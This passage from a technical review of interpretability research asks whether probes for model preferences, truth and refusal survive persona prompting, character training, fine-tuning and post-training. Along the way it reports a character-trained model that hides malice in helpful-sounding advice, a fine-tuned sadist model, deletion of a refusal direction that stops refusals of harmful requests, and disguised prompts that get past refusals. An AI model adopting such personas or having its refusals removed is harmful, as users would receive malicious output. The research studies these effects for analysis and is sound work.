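A persona prompt stays in the text the model processes, so a probe might respond to the prompt's words. To rule this out, Gilg and colleagues used versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to have different characters. This is the closest they came to comparing an original and an edited model with nothing else changed.

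Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, made these models in two stages. In the first, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements describing each character and gave them to a larger model, which wrote replies in that character's voice. The small model answered the same prompts without the statements. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the in-character replies to its own. In the second stage, the trained model produced 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those. Both stages used low-rank adapters of rank 64, which the researchers merged into the model's weights.

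The training aimed to change how the models spoke and what they valued, so changes in task choices were a side effect. The characters seem to have gone beyond surface style. Maiya and colleagues measured which personality traits the models chose to adopt. Across three base models, the trait rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training and 0.87 afterwards.

Gilg and colleagues measured utilities on 1,000 tasks for the original model and for each of the eleven characters. They fitted a probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to every character-trained version. The probe beat the utility-correlation baseline on all eleven when they used the best of five layers for each character. Choosing the layer this way favours the probe, because the baseline does not depend on the layer. For characters whose preferences stayed close to the original's, part of the gain could also come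 from removing measurement noise.

The result for the misaligned character, which was trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, is harder to dismiss. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's and 0.25 with the probe's predictions. These numbers are almost the same as those for the evil persona on Gemma, although this model was much smaller and its persona was trained into the weights instead of prompted. Training can therefore move a valuation along an axis that already existed. As with the evil prompt, the probe captured only a small part of the new preferences.

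### A fine-tuned sadist

The remaining test had the opposite result. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples. Half were replies in the voice of a sadist, and half were misaligned answers about medicine and finance, included to keep the model coherent. The fine-tuned model picked the harmful task in 78 per cent of pairs. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within about a point of the original model's.

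The comparison between the original model and the sadist used 1,207 tasks. At layer 38, a probe fitted and tested on the original model reached 0.94, and one fitted and tested on the sadist reached 0.71. The original model's probe reached −0.10 when tested on the sadist's activations and utilities, and the sadist's probe reached +0.05 when tested on the original's.

| Persona | How the model acquired it | Model | Correlation of old and new utilities | Original probe against new utilities |
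|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | prompt | Gemma-3-27B | −0.146 | +0.243 |
| Misaligned | character training | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.14 | +0.25 |
| Sadist | fine-tuning and prompt | Qwen-3.5-122B | not given | −0.10 |

Gilg and colleagues read this as a sign that the fine-tuning installed a preference structure "at least partly distinct" from the Assistant's, which in the terms used here would be a switch to a different axis. The numbers are consistent with this, but the researchers measured the sadist's utilities and recorded its activations with a sadist persona prompt, which the original model did not have. The loss of transfer could come from the new weights, the prompt or the combination.

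They compared the result with transfer of 0.4 to 0.7, which they describe as typical for prompted personas. Those figures come from Gemma, so they do not show what a prompt alone would do to Qwen, and they include personas much milder than a sadist. Transfer for Gemma's evil persona, which is closer to a sadist, was only 0.243.

In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier paper from the same project, the Assistant's probe scored −0.16 on a prompted sadist in Gemma, without any fine-tuning. That sadist was also called Damien Kross, the name of the evil persona in the latest version. The earlier probe used layer 31 and a token at the start of the model's turn, while the later one used layer 32 and the end of the user's message. Either change, or some other difference between the experiments, may explain why the score went from −0.16 to +0.243. The score of −0.10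 on a fine-tuned sadist is therefore weak evidence that changing the weights had an effect that prompting doesn't.

A probe fitted on the sadist reached 0.71, compared with 0.94 for the original model's probe. Gilg and colleagues attribute this gap partly to a smaller test set and noisier utilities. These factors can explain the gap, but they cannot explain the transferred probe's further drop, because noise that limits a refitted probe to 0.71 should still leave a good transferred probe well above zero.

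Ordinary drift from fine-tuning also looks too small to fully explain a drop from 0.94 to −0.10. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to versions that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning or from instruction training. The direction separating harmful from safe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a larger loss when a model trained on coding rewards. An unchanged probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Neither study involved preferences.

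Even so, a failed transfer does not prove that the two models lack a shared axis. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. In the original Qwen, tasks that the current persona likes are also tasks that a helpful assistant would like, so a probe could use either property and do equally well. The two sets of tasks differ only under a persona such as the sadist.

Jayabahu built a game that isolates this problem. A model had to tell an ally the truth about a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With the ally, the true value and the required answer were always the same. A probe fitted on those conversations to detect the true value scored 0.006 with the rival, ranking almost every case backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the improvement does not come purely from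 separating the true value from the required answer, but the activations clearly still contained the true value.

Gemma's personas behaved similarly. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe fitted on a villain persona predicted the prompted sadist's utilities at 0.68, although the Assistant's probe had failed. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth were close to chance at detecting lies told to please a user, but a single probe fitted on all the kinds of statement they studied did well on each. A probe fitted jointly on the original Qwen and the sadist could show whether those two contexts also share a direction.

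The utility-correlation baseline would also help, but the report on the sadist does not give it. The sadist's favourite topics were roughly the reverse of the Assistant's. If the two sets of utilities correlated at −0.5, a probe that still followed only the old preferences would score about −0.47, and a score of −0.10 would mean that the valuation had moved part of the way towards the new one. If they correlated at close to −0.10, the same score would suggest that the old valuation was still in place. Scoring the transferred probe against the old utilities on the sadist's activations would distinguish these cases.

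Separating the effect of the weights from that of the prompt would require measuring utilities and activations in both the original and the fine-tuned Qwen, each with and without the sadist prompt. If the probe failed on the fine-tuned model without the prompt but succeeded on the original model with it, the results would support the researchers' interpretation. If it failed in both cases, the new weights would not be needed to explain the failure.

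### Steering choices on Gemma and Qwen

To test whether Gemma uses the direction that the probe found, Gilg and colleagues steered the activations at layer 23 along it for one task in each pair and against it for the other. As the steering strength went from −6 to +6 per cent of the activations' average size, the chance that Gemma chose the former rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The team settled on the 6 per cent limit after seeing the results, and some tasks appeared in both the tuning and the test pairs, but these flaws are unlikely to account for such a large effect.

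Layer choice probably mattered more. In the earlier write-up, steering along a layer-31 probe's direction shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points on pairs where Gemma had no firm preference. In the later layer sweep, steering had strong effects only between layers 17 and 26.

The Assistant's direction also steered the six prompted personas. On average, it moved the chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to about 0.95. The evil persona chose a benign task over a harmful one when the researchers boosted the benign one. This counts against the idea that the direction only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because then any boost should have pushed the evil persona towards harm.

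Positive steering raised an AI judge's average evil rating of the evil persona's open-ended answers to questions about itself from 3.14 to 4.9, but left the Assistant's rating at the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to mean something like "favoured by the current persona", as we would expect if the personas share an axis but place things differently on it.

A direction can steer a model's choices without being the only one that affects them, or one the model needs. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many different vectors can steer a model in the same way. When Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 97 per cent the same. They suggest that the choice depends on many directions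 at once, though a single direction may be too small a part of the activation for its loss to matter.

Deleting the old axis does not change unedited Gemma's choices, which weakens the deletion test for distinguishing output remapping from a switch to a different axis. In the two-number example, if the deletion did not change an edited model's choices, the model must have stopped using the old axis. In Gemma, the same result after an edit would not distinguish the two explanations, because the deletion did not change the model's choices before the edit either. A researcher would first have to find a larger group of directions whose deletion changes the original model's choices, then delete that group in the edited model.

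Activation patching showed more clearly where the choice forms. Gilg and colleagues ran Gemma on pairs of tasks in both orders, then copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. Copying all layers flipped the choice in 57 per cent of cases. Copying one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the choices between layers 28 and 34, and stopped working at layer 35, by which point later processing has already used the information. Copying activations between an original and an edited model, one layer at a time, could help locate an edit.

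Steering hardly worked on Qwen-3.5-122B. The swing in choices was only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate at the layers involved (0.946 against 0.874). The pilot covered ten pairs of tasks and six layers. Steering up to 40 times harder at layer 38 produced swings between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady increase. Gilg and colleagues note that steering with a single direction tends to be weaker in *mixture-of-experts* models like Qwen, which send each token through only some of their components.

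A model may still use its valuation even when steering with the probe fails. A probe's weights describe how to read a quantity from the activations, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that adding them to the activations requires a stronger assumption. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that later layers of four language models were sensitive to only about 1 per cent of the possible directions at any one point. Ordinary probes often lay mostly outside these directions. Restricting the probes to them improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent but lowered detection accuracy by 3 per cent.

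In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) found a similar mismatch inside a single truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. Disabling features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that only the probe relied on.

Steering therefore cannot yet show whether fine-tuning replaced the sadist's old axis or left it in use. It barely moved the original Qwen's choices, so a null result on the fine-tuned model would not distinguish the two cases. Restricting the probe to directions that affect the output, as Shafran and Geva did, might give a usable test if it first worked on the original model.

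## Training models to prefer a word and reading an internal value axis

Mazeika and colleagues, like Gilg and colleagues, fitted their probes to a model's choices. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) instead asked whether a model internally tracks how likely its current approach is to succeed. They found a direction in the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that seems to do this. They then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one word each and compared the scores along that direction before and after training.

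### Building the axis from a guessing game

The axis comes from written conversations in which a player rewrites three to eight Wikipedia paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a semicolon or mentioning a musical instrument. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph and receives +1 or −1 after each one. The criterion stays the same throughout a conversation, so a player who works it out can satisfy it from then on.

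A larger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the player's turns in Qwen3-8B's style, because Qwen3-8B's own attempts would have been too erratic. This let the researchers control when the player discovered the criterion, which they set at random between the second and sixth paragraphs. Until then the player followed a plausible wrong guess, and afterwards it stated the right criterion and met it. The researchers used programs or a separate Claude judgment to check that each rewrite met or failed the criterion as intended.

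The axis uses the first paragraph after the discovery. The researchers split its tokens at the point where the text meets the criterion and subtracted one average activation from the other:

v = (average activation of the tokens after that point) − (average activation of the tokens before it).

If the criterion is to mention an instrument and the paragraph reaches the word "cello" halfway through, the tokens after "cello" go into the first average and those before it into the second. If activations had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 1) after "cello" and (2, 1) before it, v would be (3, 0). A token's score on the axis is how far its activation lies along v. Unlike a linear probe, this *difference in means* needs no fitted weights.

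Both groups of tokens come from the same paragraph, so they share a topic and a style. But one group always follows the criterion and the other always precedes it, so the axis could partly reflect position in the text. Testing the axis on new criteria can't rule this out, since the order is the same there. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may capture spurious components of this kind.

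The axis was built from 50 criteria and tested on 25 others. The procedure was repeated on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, using 35 criteria to build the axis and 13 to test it. The AUROC on the held-out criteria stayed near 0.8 after layer 20.

Evidence from outside the game matters more. In Qwen3-8B, scores on the axis differed between answers given with high and low stated confidence, and between correct and corrupted code. They also differed depending on whether the model stopped to correct itself while solving a problem, with phrases such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake". Steering towards high value suppressed this self-correction and made the model explain less, while steering towards low value made it backtrack and explore. The effects had the expected signs at several layers after layer 20, so they do not depend on layer 21, where the researchers took most of their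 measurements.

### Fifty words, before and after

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 50 items, such as "bolt cutter", and used DPO to train a separate low-rank adapter for each. Every training example offered four or five items and rewarded the model for picking the adapter's item. The constant β in the DPO formula was 0.1, which makes training change the model's preferences strongly because the loss falls slowly as the probabilities shift. The doubling and halving in the earlier example would lower the loss to only about 0.63 with this value, instead of 0.22.

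Training raised the average rate of picking the preferred item from 27 to 88 per cent. The test used 160 new prompts per model, with distractor items that had not appeared in training.

The researchers read the axis by placing the items in the assistant's reply and comparing their scores. The preferred word had the highest score in 21 per cent of trials before training, about what chance would give with four or five options, and in 36.2 per cent after training. The share rose for 44 of the 50 words.

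| Measurement | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the preferred word | 50 | 27% | 88% |
| Preferred word scores highest, in the assistant's reply | 50 | 21% | 36.2% |
| Preferred word scores highest, in the assistant's reply | 10 | 24.1% | 35.9% |
| Preferred word scores highest, in the user's message | 10 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Avoided word scores lowest | 10 | 21.9% | 27.3% |

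The model's choices therefore changed much more than the axis did (61 percentage points versus 15). If both measurements covered the same trials, then in at least 52 per cent of trials the trained model picked its word even though another option scored higher on the axis. Some of that gap could be measurement noise, but predictions of the trained models' choices based on the axis would still be wrong more often than right.

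Training against a word had a smaller effect. Jiang and colleagues took the ten words that the original model scored highest and trained ten models to avoid them. The avoided word came last in 27.3 per cent of trials, up from 21.9 per cent before training. Even in the original model, these words came last about as often as chance would predict, so a word's rank on the axis must vary a great deal from prompt to prompt.

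The rise carried over from the multiple-choice format to ordinary sentences containing the trained words, where there was nothing to choose. The researchers used 49 control words for comparison.

The training also affected how the models wrote code, a task it did not include. The researchers asked the models to solve programming problems and to use a given word in the names of the solution and its variables. The models wrote shorter code with fewer comments when the word was one they had been trained to prefer, and longer code with more comments when it was one they had been trained to avoid. Steering the original model along the axis had the same effects, which suggests that the training changed coding style through the axis.

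One published example shows why this side effect could matter. The task is to find when the last of several ants falls off a plank. The model trained to prefer "vase" wrote a few lines of code without a comment, and mixed up the ants walking left with those walking right. For a plank of length 4, with ants walking left from positions 4 and 3 and right from 0 and 1, its code returns 1, although the last ant falls at time 4. With the control word "candle", the code included a long comment explaining the approach and returns the correct answer for those ants. A single pair cannot show that the shorter solutions are worse in general, but it is consistent with the model being more confident without being right more often.

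### Confidence or desirability

The results so far look as if training changed how the model encodes value along the same axis, but two further tests count against this interpretation. After training made a model prefer a word, the word's score rose along a direction that the researchers had found without using any of the 50 words, and the effect generalised.

One test measured the axis at the options in the user's message, which the model processes before it writes anything. If the axis represented how desirable an option is, a preferred word should score higher there as well as in the assistant's reply. In ten of the trained models, the share of trials in which the preferred word ranked highest rose only from 19.3 to 20.2 per cent in the user's message, compared with a rise from 24.1 to 35.9 per cent in the reply.

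In the other test, which was causal, the researchers steered the original model by adding the value axis to the tokens of one option in the user's message. The model picked that option about 38 per cent of the time without steering, and less often when steered in either direction.

Steering at that position can work. Jiang and colleagues showed this with a second direction built from the same game, which they call the boundary axis. They took the average activation in the paragraph after the first +1 and subtracted the average in the paragraph before it, where the player discovers the criterion but has not yet been praised. Adding the boundary axis to an option's tokens raised the rate of picking it from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. After DPO, the preferred word also ranked higher on this axis in both the user's message and the reply.

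Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundary axis encodes something like how good a thing is, or how likely it is to earn the user's approval, while the value axis tracks the assistant's confidence in its course of action. This explains the difference between the two positions, because the model has not committed to a course of action while it reads the user's message. Once its reply contains the rewarded word, it is doing what training reinforced.

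The preference vector of Gilg and colleagues, by contrast, was meant to capture "how much do i want this?", as *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* puts it. Adding it to the tokens of a task did change Gemma's choices, a test that the value axis fails. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with "The Value Axis", reports a similar result for emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, scored the activities with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and then steered on the tokens of half of them. A "blissful" direction raised the steered activities by 212 points on average and a "hostile" one lowered them by 303. On the conventional Elo scale, an activity that won half its comparisons against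 an equal rival would win about 77 per cent after "blissful" steering and 15 per cent after "hostile" steering.

The DPO experiment therefore produced a real internal change that generalised well and was not part of the training objective, but it was not the change in preference a researcher would have been looking for. A team that read the axis only in the assistant's reply would have reported that training had raised the word's value to the model. The boundary axis is a better candidate for the change in preference, but steering added only about six points, compared with 61 from training, so most of the new preference probably comes from something else.

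Training that involved no preference between options also supports the confidence interpretation. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems or multiple-choice science questions raised the axis score of correct answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not to questions from a benchmark the model had not been trained on.

The researchers also scored 57,432 real user prompts with the original chat model and with its base version, from before chatbot training. In the chat model, a third of the highest-scoring quarter of prompts asked it to extract information from a supplied text, while none of the lowest-scoring quarter did. Politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?" scored lowest, along with open-ended requests to write a paragraph about a place. The base model showed almost no such pattern. The lack of a clear standard for a good answer explains the low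 scores of both kinds of prompt. Reluctance might explain the scores for questions about Taiwan, but a chatbot has no obvious reason to dislike writing a paragraph about Strathaven in Scotland.

### Directions that do affect choice

Training can also change how a model uses a direction without changing the direction itself. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a direction for *valence*, how good or bad a state is. They took the average activation on passages about contentment, relief and similar states and subtracted the average on passages about distress, dread and the like. A model wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. The researchers had it process the same text again, adding the valence direction only during the turns about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model to choose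 a zone.

The visible text was the same in every condition, so only the stored results of the model's earlier processing could make a difference. In five of seven open-weight models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. The value seems to belong to the zone, because the effect on the model's own choice was about as large when the passages described a visit by a person called Maya instead of by the model (ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested). The value axis lacks desirability in this sense.

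Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on versions of one of these models, OLMo-2-32B, saved at successive stages of training. In the base version, the valence direction had almost no effect on choice. The effect was still small after supervised fine-tuning and grew mainly during DPO. But the valence directions built separately at each stage had cosines close to 1, so the direction barely changed. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* similarly reports that, for a model trained in a maze, the direction that separates rewarded from punished moves affects behaviour in much the same way before the maze training as after it.

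In terms of the two-number example, DPO seems to have made later layers use a number that was already there. A transferred valence probe could give the same readings before and after DPO and so miss the change. Berg and Kaiser detected it by steering both versions along the same direction. Their experiment did not aim to change any particular preference, because it studied OLMo's general training as a chatbot.

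Even a direction that steers behaviour may represent something narrower than its name suggests. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a direction that separates good from bad outcomes in a maze, where an unavoidable wind carries the model's character to a reward or a punishment. In some runs, the model received a warning three moves ahead. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on runs with a warning kept only 24 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on runs without one. If the direction measured how good the outcome was, the warning should have made no difference once the model had been told the result.

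Li and colleagues then repeated their tests after reinforcement learning in the maze. The direction's share of the explained variation in the model's future reward rose from about 3 to 38 per cent. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between the model's moves after good and bad warnings by 2 per cent before training and by 19 per cent afterwards. Accuracy on runs without a warning remained poor, with 40 per cent retained. These figures come from a single training run.

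Running the same removal test on the 50 word-trained models would show how much of their 88 per cent depends on the value axis or the boundary axis. Removing either axis from only the option tokens or only the reply would also show whether the models choose while reading the options or only as they begin to answer.

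## Truth and refusal directions before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a *base model*. They then turn it into a chatbot through *post-training*, with methods such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. Post-training changes the model a lot, though it doesn't aim at a chosen set of preferences, and several developers publish both versions of their models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used such models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* to find out which internal directions survive post-training. The direction that separates true from false statements stayed almost the same, but the direction behind refusals changed.

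They compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, along with a version of each base model that had received only supervised fine-tuning (the SFT model).

### The truth direction

The statements came from six datasets with clear right answers, covering subjects such as city locations ("The city of Paris is in France"), translations of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. Du and colleagues computed the truth direction as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at the last token, using layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. They built the direction from five datasets and tested it as a probe on the sixth.

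They plot the cosine similarities between the models' truth directions as heatmaps and describe the similarities as high. The transfer results are more informative. On Llama's Instruct model, the base model's direction classified 95.9 per cent of the statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7 per cent for the Instruct model's own direction. Across the six datasets, the base direction's accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below the Instruct direction's to 3.8 points above it, and was slightly higher on average.

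Du and colleagues then steered the models. Each prompt gave four labelled examples and a final statement, which the model had to call TRUE or FALSE. They added the truth direction when the statement was false and subtracted it when it was true, then measured how far the answer moved. If d is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect on false statements is

(d after steering − d before steering) ÷ (1 − d before steering).

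A value of 1 means that steering moved the answer all the way to TRUE. If d rose from −0.8 to 0.8, the effect would be 1.6 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.89. On the Llama SFT and Instruct models, the base direction's effect was always within 0.04 of the effect of the model's own direction. The later layers of the post-trained models therefore still respond to the base direction, which accurate probe readings alone could not establish.

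Post-training is unlikely to change how a model represents where Paris is, however, so this tests whether a direction survives training aimed at other things. Results from Ying and colleagues suggest that a direction can change where training does have an effect. When they used probes for ordinary truth to detect lies told to please a user, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A value direction could likewise hold steady for options that the training didn't affect and fail for the ones it targeted, so a transferred probe needs testing on both.

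### Patching facts between models

Du and colleagues also used activation patching to compare where the base and Instruct versions of Llama store facts. They copied activations one at a time from a run on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a run on a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". Copying had a strong effect at the city's name, the country's name and the last token. They mapped the effects over all layers and tokens, and the two models' maps had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven datasets. They set effects in the weaker half of the scale to zero before computing the correlations, which therefore mainly show that the strongest effects occur in the same places in both models.

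The same locations could still hold different representations, so Du and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one model into the other. *Forward* patching, from the base model into the post-trained one, almost always worked. Zhang (2025), a co-author, describes the base model's representations as working almost as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own, in slides for the talk *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. *Backward* patching, from the post-trained model into the base one, often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and also develops new ones, which the base model cannot use.

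Patching in both directions would also be useful after a preference edit. In the two-number example, a backward patch of X's activation makes the original model pick Y only after Edit 2, because that edit's new encoding is enough on its own to change the choice. In a real model, a failed backward patch would be harder to interpret, because the edited model might value X as before or might represent a new value for X in a form the original model cannot use.

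### The refusal direction

For refusals, Du and colleagues also used Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B. They computed each model's refusal direction as the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and kept the direction from the layer and token that worked best. They tested it on 100 new prompts of each kind, deleting the direction to prevent refusals of harmful requests and adding it to cause refusals of harmless ones. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

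These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after deletion | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | no intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | no intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
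| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, while the Instruct model's direction controlled its refusals almost completely. The result for Gemma was similar. Deleting the Instruct direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 0 per cent, while deleting the base direction reduced them only to 87 per cent.

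Two other results are less clear-cut. Adding the base direction to the Llama SFT model made it refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, a higher rate than in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest this is simply because the SFT model is easier to push into refusing. In Qwen, deleting the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 per cent, close to the 4 per cent reached by deleting Qwen's own direction. The base direction therefore kept some influence, and the abstract's phrase "limited forward transferability" describes the results better than a complete loss would.

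Du and colleagues also state that refusal directions transfer backward, from the post-trained model to the base model. Their own experiments test only forward transfer, and they credit the backward result to Kissane and colleagues (2024). Refusal directions would then transfer best backward, while truth directions transfer best forward. This may be because a base model seldom refuses, so its own refusal direction is a poor estimate, but it can already write an apology if steered to.

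The SFT direction worked well on Llama's Instruct model, although the two models were trained separately from the same base, the SFT model by the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu project and the Instruct model by Meta. Refusal directions from models trained by different teams therefore seem partly interchangeable. The separate training also means that the effect of DPO cannot be determined from the gap between the two models, although Du and colleagues suggest that DPO explains part of that gap.

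### What a low cosine can reflect

Du and colleagues describe the cosine between the base and post-trained refusal directions as "very low". In Llama, they took the base direction from the fourth-last token, the SFT direction from the second-last and the Instruct direction from the last. They also gave the base model a plain "User" and "Assistant" template, while the other two models had their official chat formats. Some of the difference may therefore come from the prompts. The interventions on Gemma are better evidence that the direction itself changed, because both directions came from the same layer and token position.

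*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted after an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct. For some factual tasks, the instruction made the two probes almost perpendicular without any change to the model's weights. However, a low cosine need not mean a separate encoding, since Gilg and colleagues' persona probes had low cosines and still transferred.

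Studies that compare more stages of training find that most of the change happens between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed the published checkpoints of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute, and found no working refusal direction in the base model. A working direction was present after supervised fine-tuning, and it stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through DPO and reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for a probe direction that detects whether a model is being tested. The cosines were at least 0.998 among the OLMo checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, but between these and the base model they were 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model.

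This matters for preference edits because researchers usually apply them to a finished chat model. If further training of a chat model rarely rotates a direction much, a large rotation after a small preference edit would be more surprising than the same rotation between a base model and its chat version.

Similar directions can also accompany very different behaviour. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They used plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and dispreferred replies. All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In each model, the directions from ORPO and plain fine-tuning were more similar to each other than either was to the direction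 from training with reasoning.

In Gemma's later layers, the cosine between the plain and ORPO directions was between 0.72 and 0.8. Harmful prompts, many of them disguised to get past refusals, succeeded 31 per cent of the time against the plain version and never against the ORPO version. They succeeded 8 per cent of the time against the version trained with reasoning, whose direction differed more. The ORPO version was also trained on fewer prompts, because ORPO needs pairs of replies, so the method was not the only difference. Even so, the cosine did not predict which models would resist harmful prompts.

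### Similarity scores for whole activation spaces

To find a direction, the researcher has to choose labels, such as true and false. Other measures compare the full activations. Suppose both models process the same n texts. At one layer, their activations form two tables, X for the original model and Y for the edited one, with one row per text and one column per number in the activation. Researchers first *centre* each table by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column.

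*Procrustes alignment* finds the rotation or reflection R that minimizes the sum of squared differences between XR and Y. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ. The mismatch is the difference that remains after alignment.

*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a single score between 0 and 1. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), which uses it to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, writes it as

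CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The formula is equivalent to making a table of how similar each text is to every other text in one model, making the same table for the other model, and taking the cosine between the two tables. CKA is therefore high when texts that were close together before training are still close together afterwards. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling one model's activations leaves it unchanged.

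### A perfect score with reversed preferences

That indifference to reflections is a serious problem for measuring values. Take a model whose activations have two numbers, a and b, and which prefers whichever option has the larger b. It processes four options:

| Option | Original activation | After mirroring b | After adding an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (1, 2, 3) |
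| Book | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1, −3) |
| Parking fine | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1, −3) |
| Broken leg | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2, 3) |

The original model ranks the kayak first and the broken leg last. If training turns every (a, b) into (a, −b) and leaves the final rule unchanged, all six pairwise choices reverse and the broken leg ranks first.

The columns already average zero, so CKA needs no further centring. The entries of YᵀX are 4, 2, −2 and −10, and their squares add up to 124. ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √124, so CKA is 124 ÷ (√124 × √124) = 1. The mismatch after Procrustes alignment is zero, because reflecting b turns one table into the other. The reflection appears in the matrix R, but a researcher who looks only at the mismatch will miss it.

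CKA can just as easily mislead in the opposite direction, by falling when no choice changes. Suppose training leaves a and b alone but adds a third number to the activation, recording something irrelevant to the choice, such as whether the text is about sport. The rule still compares b, so no choice changes, but ‖YᵀY‖ rises from √124 to √1,420 and CKA falls to about 0.30. The third number has this effect only because it varies between texts. If training had added 3 to every option, centring would have removed the shift and CKA would have stayed at 1.

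| Measure | After mirroring b | After adding an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices reversed | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes mismatch, as a share of the squared size of Y | 0% | 72% |
| Average cosine between an option's old and new activations | −0.30 | 0.51 |
| Cosine between the old and new directions from disliked to liked options, by the original ranking | −1 | 1 |

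*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) uses the fourth measure, which compares the two models' activations for each text separately, as a complement to CKA. The fourth measure falls in both cases here, so it shows that something changed but not whether the change matters.

Only the last measure matches the choices, and only because it keeps the original ranking as its labels. If the researcher refitted the direction on the edited model's own choices, the cosine would be 1 after the mirroring too, since larger b still wins. Du and colleagues did not face this problem with truth, because training does not change which statements are true. A preference edit does change the labels, so a cosine between value directions means little unless the researcher states which model's choices defined each direction.

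The mirroring changes the encoding along the same axis, and a transferred probe on b would correctly predict all the new choices. If a researcher first aligned the two models with Procrustes, the alignment would undo the change, and the old probe would then reproduce the old ranking perfectly. Alignment is the right step if training has mirrored both the activations and the rule that reads them, as in harmless drift. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing the probe's predictions, with and without alignment, to the model's actual choices.

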